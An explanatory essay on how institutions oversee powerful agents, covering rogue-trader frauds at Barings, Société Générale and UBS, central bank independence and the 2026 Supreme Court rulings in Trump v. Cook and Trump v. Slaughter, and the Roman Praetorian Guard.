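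A trading desk is a small team that buys and sells one family of products. Many desks trade futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed today. If a deal with a customer would cost the bank money when German shares fall, the desk hedges by making an opposite deal, so that gains on one cancel losses on the other. Arbitrage also pairs two deals, buying where the price is slightly lower and selling where it is slightly higher. A desk may also bet the bank's own money on which way prices will go, usually within a limit.

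Banks check traders in several ways:

- Segregation of duties means dividing a process so that nobody both carries out a transaction and records or checks it. Traders work in the front office. A back office records their deals and moves the money, and many banks have a middle office that checks profits and positions.
- Position limits cap the size of a desk's bets, usually after subtracting sales from purchases.
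- For confirmation, the back office asks the other party to a deal whether it agrees that the deal exists.
- In a daily reconciliation, staff compare the traders' records with the accounts and with outside statements. They call a mismatch a "break".
- Compulsory leave, often two weeks at a stretch, puts somebody else in charge of a trader's positions.
- Risk staff who don't report to the trading managers measure the positions themselves.
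- Internal auditors test whether all this happens, and an outside firm audits the accounts.

### Hiding 100 million euros

Suppose a trader with a limit of €5 million buys futures worth €100 million. To hide them, he enters a fake sale of the same size to a real customer. The risk system subtracts one from the other and shows no exposure. If the market then falls by 5 percent, the bank loses €5 million.

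| | Real purchase | Invented sale | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure in the books | €100 million | −€100 million | 0 |
| Gain or loss in the books | −€5 million | +€5 million | 0 |
| Actual gain or loss | −€5 million | 0 | −€5 million |

A limit on the net position can't catch this, and neither can risk staff who rely on the trader's own entries. Asking the customer to confirm the sale can, because the customer would deny it. Tracking cash also works. Futures exchanges collect losses every day, so the bank has to pay out €5 million, while the invented sale brings nothing in. The trader therefore has to stop anyone from confirming the sale and find an excuse for the payment. He has to keep doing both for as long as the position is open, which is why banks make traders take holidays.

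Hiding a loss also gives a trader a reason to take more risk. If he admits to losing €5 million, he will probably lose his job. A bigger bet might win the money back, and if it fails, he loses the job he would probably have lost anyway.

### Barings, 1995

Nick Leeson ran the Singapore futures office of Barings, Britain's oldest merchant bank. His job was to profit from small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges. Instead, he bet on Japanese shares and bonds and hid the losses in an account numbered 88888.

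When Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, presented the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) to Parliament that July, he said the hidden losses had passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994 (Hansard, 1995). They reached £827 million when the bank collapsed in February 1995. Closing the remaining positions brought the total to £927 million, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). Barings had only about £350 million of capital.

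Leeson had been hiding trades for two and a half years. He ran the back office, so he did not need to deceive it. Internal auditors reviewed the Singapore office in the summer of 1994 and recommended that he give up the back office, but Barings left him in charge of it. The Independent reported that the same auditors thought the bank could maintain its profits by keeping Leeson "as long as possible".

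Barings should have caught Nick Leeson by looking at the money it was sending to Singapore. Its London office kept sending it without checking what it was for. Managers believed they were lending it to customers, which would have meant lending more than £300 million against about £31 million of collateral. Just before the collapse, the money sent to Singapore came to twice the group's capital.

According to a timeline in The Independent's *Cover-up sealed the fate of Barings*, in January 1995 the Singapore exchange alerted Barings to problems with account 88888, and the outside auditors, Coopers & Lybrand, asked about a missing $75 million. Leeson avoided meetings with executives who wanted explanations, and on 23 February he fled. A quarter of the total loss came on a single day, so periodic reports to a regulator would hardly have helped by then.

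### Société Générale, 2008

Jérôme Kerviel worked on turbo warrants at Société Générale in Paris. The warrants let customers bet on share prices mostly with the bank's money, and he was supposed to hedge them. *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's own inspectors, reconstructs what he did instead.

He started in 2005 with hidden positions of up to €15 million. By June 2007 he had bet €28 billion that share indexes would fall. He closed that position in August, built another of €30 billion, closed it in November, and ended the year with a profit of €1.5 billion. In January 2008 he bet €49 billion that the indexes would rise, almost 400 times his desk's limit of €125 million. The bank discovered the position on 20 January and sold it over the next three days at a loss of €6.4 billion, or €4.9 billion after subtracting his earlier profit.

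Kerviel entered 947 invented trades like the one in the example. He dated many of them to start far in the future, because banks confirm such trades only a few days before they start. He cancelled each one before confirmation was due and entered another. He also had to hide his profits, since a gain of €1.5 billion would have exposed the bets behind it. In March 2007, for instance, he recorded a purchase of 2,266,500 SolarWorld shares at €63 and a sale of the same number at €53, which created a loss of €22.7 million on paper. When colleagues asked questions, he lied, and seven times he backed up his story with a forged email.

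The inspectors found few cases where control staff had broken the rules. But the rules did not require anyone to check cancelled trades, trades with delayed starts, or the size of positions before offsetting sales against purchases. Staff were satisfied once Kerviel had explained or corrected an anomaly. They rarely reported one to a superior unless a procedure required it, even when the sum was enormous. Kerviel also varied his fabrications so that the questions came from different departments.

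Kerviel's managers also had many warnings. His direct manager left in January 2007, and the bank took more than two months to replace him. In March, Kerviel approved his own main results. The new manager had no experience of running a trading desk and did not examine his traders' deals. In November, the Eurex exchange asked about Kerviel's trading, including a purchase of 6,000 German index futures, worth about €1.2 billion, within two hours, but the manager did not react. A more senior manager raised Kerviel's reluctance to take holidays four times, but accepted his explanations, which usually involved his father's death.

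Risk.net's *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds* reports 93 alerts about Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at Société Générale. An earlier committee counted 75 that the bank failed to follow up properly, according to the Mail & Guardian. Accountants finally caught Kerviel while calculating how much capital the bank needed in case its trading partners failed to pay.

### UBS, 2011

In July 2008, UBS risk staff studied the Kerviel case to see whether a rogue trader could do the same at their bank. They found no weakness that anyone could exploit for long, but noted that reports on cancelled trades were ineffective and that support staff did not challenge traders enough. They also suggested a separate review of the business in exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which are investment funds that trade like shares. Five months later, Kweku Adoboli, a trader on the ETF desk in London, was hiding trades.

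According to the *Final Notice* (2012) from the FSA, then Britain's financial regulator, a follow-up review in December 2010 concluded that new software and training had fixed the weaknesses. The reviewers decided against a separate ETF review because auditors had recently covered the desk. By September 2011 Adoboli had lost $2.3 billion.

The new software was meant to alert supervisors to late, cancelled and amended trades. In April 2011 UBS moved the desk to another division, and a supervisor in the United States replaced one who had sat near the traders in London. The ETF alerts kept going to the old supervisor. The alerts on futures did not work until 26 August, and after that they went only to the traders.

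That summer the desk broke its risk limits four times in about three weeks. On one of those days the supervisor congratulated the traders on their profit and reminded them to ask permission for large positions. The desk had earned $9 million in all of 2010 but reported $52 million for the second quarter of 2011 alone, and its managers did not ask how. In August Adoboli asked for adjustments totaling $1.6 billion to the daily profit figures, and a junior controller let them through.

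Operations staff at UBS did find breaks, including some caused by invented trades with nobody on the other side. But they saw their job as helping traders clear breaks, and some colleagues hoped to become traders. The desk had always produced a lot of breaks, so junior staff were not surprised by more. The Swiss regulator, FINMA (2012), concluded that UBS would have detected the fraud sooner with better controls.

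### The same pattern elsewhere

Toshihide Iguchi traded American government bonds at Daiwa Bank's New York branch and also kept the records of the bonds it held. He sold customers' bonds to cover his losses and forged the statements. Yasuo Hamanaka was the star copper trader of the Japanese company Sumitomo. In 1991 a broker told the London Metal Exchange that Hamanaka had asked him to confirm trades that never took place, but Hamanaka kept trading for another five years.

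John Rusnak traded currencies at Allfirst, a Baltimore bank owned by Allied Irish Banks. He recorded fake pairs of options and persuaded the back office not to confirm them by arguing that their payments would cancel out. Risk staff checked his positions with exchange rates that came through his own computer.

| Trader | Loss | Hidden for | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iguchi, Daiwa | $1.1 billion | 11 years | He confessed in a letter to the bank's president in 1995 |
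| Leeson, Barings | £927 million | 2½ years | He fled while auditors and executives were asking questions |
| Hamanaka, Sumitomo | $2.6 billion | About 10 years | He confessed in 1996, after the company moved him to another job |
| Rusnak, Allfirst | $691 million | About 5 years | Staff tried to confirm his trades in 2002, and he stopped coming to work |
| Kerviel, Société Générale | €4.9 billion | 2½ years | Accountants investigated an odd capital figure |
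| Adoboli, UBS | $2.3 billion | Nearly 3 years | He confessed by email after accountants questioned his trades |

Ordinary checks helped to end at least four of these frauds, so the checks were not worthless. They were just years late.

### Why nobody acted

Missing controls explain the collapse of Barings better than they explain the losses at Société Générale and UBS. Leeson would have needed an accomplice if someone else had run the back office. But his employers knew about this gap six months before the collapse and left it open. UBS had the reports on cancelled trades that Société Générale lacked, but sent them to the wrong people. The Société Générale inspectors worked for the bank, and a missing procedure was a less embarrassing finding for it than a manager who knew about the fraud.

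Singapore's inspectors blamed "institutional incompetence" and a general lack of understanding, according to the South China Morning Post's *Barings management blamed for collapse*, but the British inquiry did not think Leeson's business was complex. They can both be right, since managers may have misunderstood a simple business. It takes no mathematics to see that arbitrage with almost no risk should not make a fortune, yet Leeson's supposed arbitrage at one point brought in more than 60 percent of Barings' worldwide revenue from derivatives (contracts such as futures and options).

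I think the profits explain a lot of this incuriosity.

Barings' draft accounts for 1994 showed a profit of £102 million, after managers set aside the same amount for bonuses. Leeson hid losses of £185 million that year, so anyone who investigated his results would have put colleagues' bonuses at risk. Kerviel's declared earnings grew sixfold in 2007, to €43 million. He attributed €25 million of that to a new strategy, but the inspectors calculated that it could have earned only about €3 million.

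All three official inquiries found that managers had failed to question a profitable trader. That fits Bunn and Sagan's point that people often don't act on warning signs, but hindsight makes the signs look clearer than they were. Kerviel ranked only 15th among 143 traders in his division for profits on the bank's own account, so investigating everyone who did as well would have meant investigating a number of honest people. UBS managers expected the ETF desk to earn more after they raised its limits. Whether a trader's approved strategy could have produced a profit is a better test than the profit's size, and Kerviel and Leeson would both have failed it.

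The remaining explanation is that managers knew and tolerated it. According to Mediapart, Kerviel insisted from the start that his superiors knew what he was doing, and they denied it. The inspectors found emails, from November 2004 onwards, in which his first manager discussed bets that had nothing to do with his job. In 2005 that manager caught him holding about €10 million of Allianz shares overnight without a hedge, and reprimanded him informally. This shows that the manager tolerated small violations, but it doesn't show that anyone above Kerviel knew about the billions.

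The inspectors had stronger suspicions about a trading assistant in the independent operations division, who was supposed to check Kerviel's work. He had entered almost 15 percent of the invented trades. On 31 December 2007 he emailed Kerviel a figure of €1,464,129,513, very close to the hidden profit. He denied complicity, and only Kerviel stood trial. French judges convicted Kerviel in 2010 and ordered him to repay the full €4.9 billion. In 2016 an appeal court cut this to €1 million because the bank's own failings had contributed so much to the loss.

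Singapore's inspectors made the more serious accusation that Peter Norris, Barings' chief executive, and James Bax, its regional head, had covered up the missing $75 million in early 1995. Both men denied it. The inspectors found it "implausible" that managers had believed Leeson could earn so much at so little risk, and pointed out that Barings uncovered account 88888 within hours of his disappearance. If they were right, a cover-up helps explain the last month, when Barings lost most of the money, but not the two years before it.

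At UBS, Adoboli kept a secret reserve of undeclared profits, which he called the "Umbrella", to smooth his desk's results. John Hughes, the most senior trader on the desk, learned of it in January 2011. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2014), Hughes felt "a bit sick" at first, but within weeks he was suggesting how much to put into the reserve, and he later asked for some of it to cover a loss of his own. Hughes admitted "lying every day" to management, but believed that nobody above him knew. At his trial, Adoboli blamed the culture at UBS, according to HuffPost UK's *UBS Fined £29.7m Over Rogue Trader Kweku Adoboli* (2012). The jury convicted him of fraud, and he received a seven-year sentence.

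On this evidence, managers could have understood the warnings about traders whose profits they liked, but mostly ignored them. Allowing small breaches made the warnings easier to ignore, because a trader who was already breaking minor rules did not stand out when he broke major ones.

### What regulators changed

In 2004 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, agreed that banks should hold capital against operational risk, meaning losses from fraud, mistakes and faulty systems. Capital helps a bank survive such losses without preventing them. Barings failed because it lost more than twice its capital, whereas Société Générale and UBS survived larger losses. A regulator can also demand more capital from a bank with poor controls, as the Swiss regulator considered doing after the Adoboli case, according to Fox Business' *Swiss regulator beefs up control measures at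 UBS*. But under European Union rules that took effect in January 2025, the basic requirement depends on the size of a bank's business and not on its past losses, so it is the same for careless and careful banks of the same size.

Regulators have also tried to make individuals answerable. Nobody at Barings accepted responsibility for Leeson in 1994. Since March 2016 Britain has required each top manager of a bank to have a written statement of their responsibilities. If something goes wrong in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it.

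British regulators have seldom penalised managers under these rules. In 2023 they fined a former chief information officer of TSB, a British bank, £81,620 over a botched move to a new computer system. Penalties might be rare because managers have become more careful, or because such cases are hard to prove. In July 2025 the British government proposed halving the burden the rules place on firms, partly by having regulators approve fewer appointments in advance.

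The hidden trades discovered since UBS have mostly been smaller. A junior metals trader at the London branch of Macquarie, an Australian bank, recorded more than 400 invented trades over 20 months before the bank noticed in 2022. Unwinding his positions cost about $58 million. Better controls may be part of the reason hidden trades have been smaller, but banks also make fewer bets with their own money than before the financial crisis, so traders have less legitimate trading in which to hide unauthorized trades.

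Firms still ignore warnings. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined the hedge fund manager Two Sigma $90 million. By 2019 its employees had noticed that staff could alter the firm's trading models without approval, but the firm did not address the problem until 2023. By then a researcher had changed more than a dozen models, and some clients had earned about $165 million less than they should have. Two Sigma repaid them. Prosecutors charged the researcher in September 2025, alleging that he had changed the models to increase his pay.

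In September 2026 the SEC fined Merrill Lynch $7.5 million because a threshold in its risk-scoring software had kept potentially suspicious transactions from reaching human investigators, according to IBTimes UK's *Merrill Lynch Fined $7.5M After Its System Flagged Suspicious Transactions* (2026). The software monitored customers rather than traders, but UBS had a similar problem with alerts that never reached anyone who would act on them.

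### The traders nobody caught

We know about these traders because they lost money. Kerviel built and closed two enormous positions in 2007 without being caught. If he had stopped that December, the bank would have had an unexplained gain somewhere in its accounts, but no loss to investigate. In early February 1995, Leeson briefly won back everything he had lost since the start of the year. A trader who hides a small loss, recovers it and deletes the invented trade leaves almost no evidence.

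Société Générale searched for other traders who had used Kerviel's methods and found none, though the search would have missed anyone who used a different method. Collections of industry losses also miss cases. *ORX News*, for example, covers only losses that are already public.

Banks also have little reason to publicise a fraud that the back office stopped in its first week. Counting the frauds that were never discovered would make the controls look worse than the public cases suggest, while counting those caught early would make them look better. Nobody knows which are more common, so we can't calculate a failure rate from the famous cases, just as we can't from Bunn and Sagan's. But the famous cases do show that a bank can have nearly all the standard controls and still miss a €49 billion position.

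Having separate staff check trades (segregation of duties) works only if the checkers get information that the trader can't alter, such as a counterparty's confirmation or an exchange's demand for cash. They also need the standing to reject a star trader's explanation, and careers that don't depend on pleasing him. Even then, they usually find a bad trade after it has happened, so checking afterwards is enough only if the bank can survive the most a trader could lose before being caught.

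## Central banks: independence with a narrow mandate

The people most tempted to misuse a central bank's power are often the politicians above it, whereas Nick Leeson's bosses at Barings would have stopped him if they had understood what he was doing. A central bank creates the country's money and steers short-term interest rates. When it cuts rates, borrowing gets cheaper, people spend more and firms hire. Prices tend to rise later, often after a year or more, so an election may come after the hiring but before the price rises.

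In 1971 President Nixon, who faced an election the next year, pressed Arthur Burns, the chairman of the US Federal Reserve, for looser monetary policy. *How Richard Nixon Pressured Arthur Burns* (Abrams, 2006) describes their conversations, drawing on the White House tapes. Inflation passed 12 percent in 1974, though oil prices and the end of wage and price controls explain much of that. Many countries have since made their central banks independent, which means the law protects the bank's decisions from direction by the government of the day.

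### Why a promise of low inflation is hard to keep

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that even well-meaning policymakers can end up with inflation that nobody wants. Robert Barro and David Gordon put the argument into a small model in 1983. A central bank chooses inflation, π, to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = ½aπ² − b(π − πᵉ)

The first term is the harm from inflation, and a is the weight the bank gives it. In the second term, πᵉ is the inflation people expect. Workers and firms agree wages in advance based on πᵉ, so if prices rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper relative to prices, firms hire more people and output rises. b is the value of each percentage point of surprise inflation.

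Suppose the bank has discretion, so it chooses inflation after everyone has agreed wages. The marginal harm from inflation is aπ and the marginal benefit is b, so the bank raises inflation until the two are equal, at π = b/a. But people anticipate this and expect inflation of b/a, so it doesn't surprise them and output is no higher than before. The country has higher inflation and a loss of b²/(2a). If the bank could commit to zero inflation and people believed it, the loss would be zero.

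With a = 1, b = 4 and inflation in percent, the possibilities are:

| People expect | The bank delivers | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 4 | −8 (a gain) |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | 16 |

Whatever people expect, the bank does better by 8 if it delivers 4 percent inflation than if it delivers zero, so nobody has reason to believe a promise of zero. Inflation is painful to end because a bank that suddenly delivers zero when people expected 4 percent causes a recession, as the last row shows.

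Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Fed, wrote in *Central Banking in Theory and Practice* (1998) that he never saw this temptation at work there. Barro and Gordon noted that a central bank might resist it to protect its reputation, since people who have been fooled once will expect inflation next time. The model is therefore a doubtful description of central bankers. It fits politicians better, because a president six months from an election has less use for a reputation that would bring benefits in ten years.

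### A stricter banker, or a fine

Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that society should appoint a "conservative" central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If the banker's weight on inflation, a, is 4 instead of 1, inflation falls from 4 percent to 4/4, or 1 percent. The public's loss, calculated with its own a of 1, falls from 8 to 0.5.

In this simple model a stricter banker is always better. Rogoff's full version adds shocks, such as a jump in oil prices, that raise inflation and unemployment together. A banker who cared only about prices would fight that inflation no matter how many jobs were lost, so the best choice is someone stricter than the public who still gives some weight to employment. Appointing such a banker only works if the government can't sack them the first time their strictness hurts.

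Carl Walsh's *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (1995) suggests a contract instead. The government charges the banker a penalty, t, for each point of inflation, perhaps by cutting his pay. The banker now stops raising inflation where aπ = b − t, so setting t = b brings inflation to zero. Because the penalty is the same for every point, it cancels the temptation to inflate without making him overreact to an oil shock.

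That same year, Bennett McCallum objected that the government enforcing the contract would have its own reasons to want inflation. New Zealand came closest to trying such a contract. Under a 1989 law, the governor of its central bank agreed on an inflation target with the finance minister and could lose his job for missing it. Inflation rose above the agreed band of 0 to 2 percent in the mid-1990s, but the governor, Don Brash, stayed. Keeping him was probably sensible because the miss was small, but it left the threat of dismissal untested.

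### Who picks the goal

Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer (1994) distinguished a central bank's freedom to choose its goal from its freedom to choose its instruments. The Bank of England has had only the freedom to choose its instruments since 1997. It sets interest rates, but the government sets its inflation target, currently 2 percent. The Fed has some of both freedoms. Congress told it to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, but gave no numbers, and the Fed chose its own inflation target of 2 percent in 2012.

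The inflation-bias model supports letting a central bank control only its instrument, such as the interest rate, and not its inflation target. A government that announces a target well in advance surprises nobody, so it gains nothing by setting the target high. The bias arises when the government can change policy after people have signed their contracts.

A bank that answered to nobody would be a custodian without a principal, so countries surround independence with ways to hold the bank to account:

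| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Statute | Congress wrote the Fed's goals into law and can rewrite them |
| Narrow, measurable target | If British inflation misses the target by more than one point, the Bank's governor must publish a letter explaining why |
| Fixed terms | The Fed's seven governors serve staggered terms of 14 years |
| Removal only for cause | A president can't dismiss a governor over a disagreement about interest rates |
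| Published votes | The Bank of England reports how each member of its rate-setting committee voted |
| Hearings | The Fed's chair testifies to Congress twice a year |
| Audit | Outside accountants check the Fed's books, though the law keeps Congress's auditors away from its interest-rate decisions |
| Legislative override | In an extreme economic emergency the British Treasury can give the Bank orders, which lapse after 28 days unless Parliament approves them |

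The override lets elected politicians take back control, but it isn't a weakness, because they have to do it openly and put their names to it. Nixon, by contrast, pressured Burns in private.

Fixed, staggered terms limit how quickly a US president can replace the Fed's board. One of the seven seats comes up every two years, the first about a year after a president takes office, so a president who filled only expired terms would need about seven years to appoint a majority. Governors often leave early, which shortens that time. Five presidents of the Fed's regional banks, which belong to commercial banks, vote on interest rates alongside the seven governors. But the board has to approve the regional bank presidents' appointments, so whoever controls four governors could in time shape the whole committee.

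### Does it lower inflation?

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from the mid-1950s to the late 1980s in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993). Germany and Switzerland had the most independent central banks and average inflation of about 3 percent. Spain, Italy and New Zealand had some of the least independent and averaged more than 7 percent. Independence made no visible difference to growth or unemployment. This fits the model, in which discretion produces no extra output.

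Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) built a finer measure of independence for 72 countries. They scored each central bank's statute from 0 to 1 on 16 features, covering the governor's appointment and dismissal, who makes policy, the bank's goals, and limits on lending to the government. Higher scores went with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones. The three economists therefore also counted how often governors lost their jobs, and this did predict inflation in developing countries. Argentina went through nearly one governor a year, so a long term set by statute could mean very little there.

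Later research is more favorable to the statutes. In *More Effective than We Thought* (2020), Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez studied 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013 and found that greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation there too. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues (2008) found that reforms helped most where politicians faced moderate checks on their power. Strong checks left less to fix, and very weak ones let politicians ignore the new law.

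Independence may not be what causes low inflation, because countries where the public hates inflation may choose independent banks and would have had low inflation anyway. Germans, for example, remembered the hyperinflation of 1923. Adam Posen argued in *Why Central Bank Independence Does Not Cause Low Inflation* (1993) that a strong financial industry opposed to inflation produces both the independent bank and the stable prices. Japan also weakens the case for independence, because it kept inflation fairly low in the 1980s with a central bank that was legally subordinate to the finance ministry.

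Comparing countries can't settle whether political pressure on a central bank raises inflation, but studying one country over time gives better evidence. Thomas Drechsel (2024) collected records of meetings and calls between American presidents and Fed officials, and used Nixon's pressure on Fed chair Arthur Burns to separate pressure from ordinary contact. He found that pressure raised inflation strongly and for a long time, with no clear benefit to economic activity.

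Turkey is a cruder test. President Erdoğan held that high interest rates cause inflation, although nearly all economists think they reduce it. He dismissed one central bank governor in 2019 and another in 2020. In March 2021 he removed a third, Naci Ağbal, two days after the bank had raised its rate by two percentage points to 19 percent. The next governor cut the rate to 14 percent by December. Official inflation reached 85 percent in October 2022. In the euro area, where the war in Ukraine was also pushing up energy bills, inflation was just under 11 percent that month. After the 2023 election Erdoğan let new governors raise the rate as high as 50 percent, but inflation was still above 40 percent at the end of 2024.

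Turks presumably disliked inflation as much in 2022 as in 2020, so a change in public attitudes can't explain the jump. But Turkey is only one country, and an extreme case. I think the evidence as a whole shows that removing independence can do great harm, but it is much weaker on how much a new statute helps a country whose politicians already show restraint.

### What unelected officials should decide

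Low inflation alone doesn't justify giving officials such power, since a dictator might deliver it too. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, tried to say when a democracy may do so in *Unelected Power* (2018). He would delegate to officials insulated from politics only if:

1. lawmakers can state the goal clearly enough for others to check whether officials have met it;
2. the public's views about the goal are reasonably settled;
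3. politicians have real trouble keeping their own promises about it;
4. there are good grounds to expect the officials' tools to work;
5. the officials won't have to make big choices about values, or about who gains and who loses;
6. the legislature has committees able to oversee them;
7. society gives enough esteem to officials who succeed that they will care about their reputation.

The last condition serves the same purpose as Walsh's penalty without requiring anyone to enforce a contract. Tucker also wants lawmakers to settle in advance how far the officials' powers can extend in an emergency, and who decides.

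Setting a short-term interest rate meets these conditions fairly well. Higher rates hurt borrowers and help savers, but rates rise and fall over the years. The fifth condition became much harder to meet after the financial crisis of 2008. Short-term rates were already close to zero, so central banks created money to buy government bonds and, in America, mortgage securities, to push down long-term rates too. Such purchases raise the prices of assets that richer people own, favour some borrowers over others, and make it cheaper for the government to run a deficit.

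FinRegRag's *Central Bank Independence* argues that the Fed has drifted from its mandate. Between 2005 and 2025 its securities holdings grew from about $800 billion to $6.4 trillion, while the federal debt grew from $7.9 trillion to $39 trillion. The fear is "fiscal dominance", where even a legally independent central bank keeps rates low because the Treasury can't afford higher ones.

These totals don't show that the purchases caused much inflation. Consumer prices rose to about 1.7 times their starting level over the same 20 years, or about 2.7 percent a year, not far above the target. Most of the excess came after 2020, and the Fed's independence didn't prevent it. The Fed didn't raise rates until March 2022, when inflation was already near 8 percent. Defenders of the purchases argue that the Fed had no other strong tool in 2008 and 2020, and that many more people would have lost their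 jobs if it had done nothing.

As a remedy, FinRegRag proposes legal limits on how much money the Fed may create and where it may set interest rates. The Fed could go outside these limits briefly in a crisis but would need Congress's approval to stay there. This would fit Tucker's wish for emergency rules. The weakness is that Congress spends the borrowed money, so it might approve too readily.

### Two rulings on one day

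For most of the Fed's history, nobody tested how well the law protects its governors. On 20 August 2025, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency published a letter accusing Fed governor Lisa Cook of mortgage fraud. President Trump, who had been demanding lower interest rates, called for her resignation within half an hour. Five days later he announced that he had fired her, which no president had done to a governor in the Fed's 111 years.

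Cook was accused of declaring homes in both Michigan and Atlanta to be her principal residence in 2021, before she joined the Fed. She denies fraud, and prosecutors have not charged her. Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* notes that Reuters found other mortgage papers in which she called the Atlanta property a vacation home. She sued, and a judge ordered that she stay in office while the case continued.

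On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided her case together with that of Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. Trump had dismissed Slaughter without claiming she had done anything wrong. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, six of the nine justices held that Congress may not protect FTC commissioners from dismissal. They overruled a 1935 precedent that had supported such protection for dozens of posts.

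The majority's reasoning is a serious argument against independence in general. The Constitution gives executive power to one president, whom voters can hold responsible. If he can't dismiss the people who use that power, voters have nobody to blame. The majority added that an agency free of the president often does what members of Congress want instead. *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* (Sherman, 2026) lists the labor relations and product safety boards among the other agencies the ruling affects. The dissenting justices thought it also exposed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, according to DLA Piper (2026). That commission sets security rules for private companies that hold uranium, so the people who oversee a dangerous industry from outside may now be much easier to dismiss.

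In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court preserved the Fed's independence by five votes to four. The majority relied on history. The Continental Congress printed so much money during the Revolutionary War that its currency became almost worthless, then turned to a bank whose directors answered to private stockholders. The first two Banks of the United States had similar protection. Andrew Jackson ended the second by vetoing its new charter in 1832, and repeated financial panics followed before Congress created the Fed in 1913.

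The administration argued that "cause" covers any concern a president has about a governor's conduct or fitness, and that courts can't review his decision. Cook argued that it covers only misconduct or failure in office. The majority rejected both positions. It held that a court must consider how serious the misconduct is and how it relates to the governor's work, but above all whether the charge really shows unfitness or is a way to get a more agreeable replacement. The justices did not apply this test to Cook, who won for now because Trump had given her no proper notice and no chance to answer.

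Justice Barrett, dissenting, complained that neither side had disputed whether the Fed's protection was constitutional, and saw a "serious tension" with *Slaughter*. Brookings finds it hard not to conclude that the majority simply thought political control of interest rates would be disastrous. That may well be why they made the exception, and it is a good reason, but it makes the exception hard to extend to other agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that judges may now look for a founding-era counterpart before they let Congress protect other officials from removal. That would make it harder to give a regulator of AI laboratories the same protection.

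### A second attempt

The ruling left Trump free to try again with a better procedure. In October he set up a "committee of inquiry" to advise on whether there was cause to fire Cook. Its members are Kevin Hassett, his top economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, whom he chose to lead the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; and Keith Sonderling, his choice for labor secretary, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). Cook's lawyer called the panel a façade for a decision already made. On 17 November he released a letter saying she would not appear, and the White House has said it may hold that against her.

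The hearing is due on 14 December (Talking Points Memo, *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance*, 2026). Both sides have asked the judge to pause the lawsuit in the meantime (Raw Story, *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook*, 2026). Cook was still giving speeches as a governor on 20 November.

The law has kept her in office for more than 15 months, which is far better than Turkey's governors managed, but only because she was willing to fight the president in court and the justices sided with her by one vote. The procedure the Court required will probably not stop a second dismissal, since the president makes the accusation, picks the panel and decides the outcome. Her real protection is that a judge would then have to decide whether the cause was good enough.

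A governor who keeps her seat may still feel threatened. The majority in *Trump v. Cook* worried that if any past mistake could serve as a pretext for removal, governors would think about it each time they voted. Most people have signed some form carelessly, so a pretext would be easy to find. Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, faced a criminal investigation over his testimony about a building renovation. A judge threw out the subpoenas, as Rugaber reported in *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (2026), and the Justice Department dropped the case in April. Brookings says the department reportedly did so because a Republican senator refused to let Kevin Warsh's nomination to succeed Powell go forward until the case was dropped. That senator, whose vote the president needed, may have protected Powell as much as the statute did.

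### What independence depends on

Independence suits monetary policy because outsiders can judge the results. Statisticians publish inflation every month, and neither the central bank nor (outside the worst cases) the government can hide it for long. Most people also share the goal, and the damage from a bad decision builds up slowly enough for hearings, letters and lawsuits to matter.

A central bank's independence also depends on other people being independent. Lisa Cook's seat on the Federal Reserve Board depends on federal judges whom the president can't dismiss, and on Congress leaving the Federal Reserve Act alone. A statute also protected Turkey's central bank governors, but nobody who could enforce it was willing to oppose the Turkish president.

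## Palace guards, coups and rival forces

Lisa Cook could only sue when the government tried to dismiss her, but soldiers in a similar dispute can overthrow it. Rulers need armed guards close by, and for two thousand years they have looked for ways to stop those guards from gaining power over them.

### The guards who sold an empire

Augustus, the first Roman emperor, founded the Praetorian Guard as a bodyguard of several thousand men. Most of the army was on distant frontiers, so the Guard was by far the strongest force in the capital. From AD 23 it had its own walled camp at the edge of the city, and its men had constant access to the emperor. Each new emperor paid them a bonus to buy their loyalty. Claudius, whom the Guard put on the throne in AD 41 after the murder of Caligula, gave every man 15,000 sesterces, about five years' pay. Because the bonus came at the start of a reign, it also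 gave the guards a reason to want a new emperor.

Cassius Dio's *Roman History* (translated 1927) describes what this led to in 193, when Dio was a senator in Rome. The emperor Pertinax had come to power that January and found only a million sesterces in the treasury. He sold his predecessor's statues, horses and furniture to pay the guards 12,000 sesterces each, but he also stopped them from plundering. In March about 200 of them marched on the palace with drawn swords. Dio thought the night guard and the cavalry could probably have killed them. But no other soldiers stood in their way, and the palace servants opened the doors. Pertinax went out to reason with them. They looked at the ground and put their swords away, until one man attacked him and the rest joined in, killing him after a reign of 87 days.

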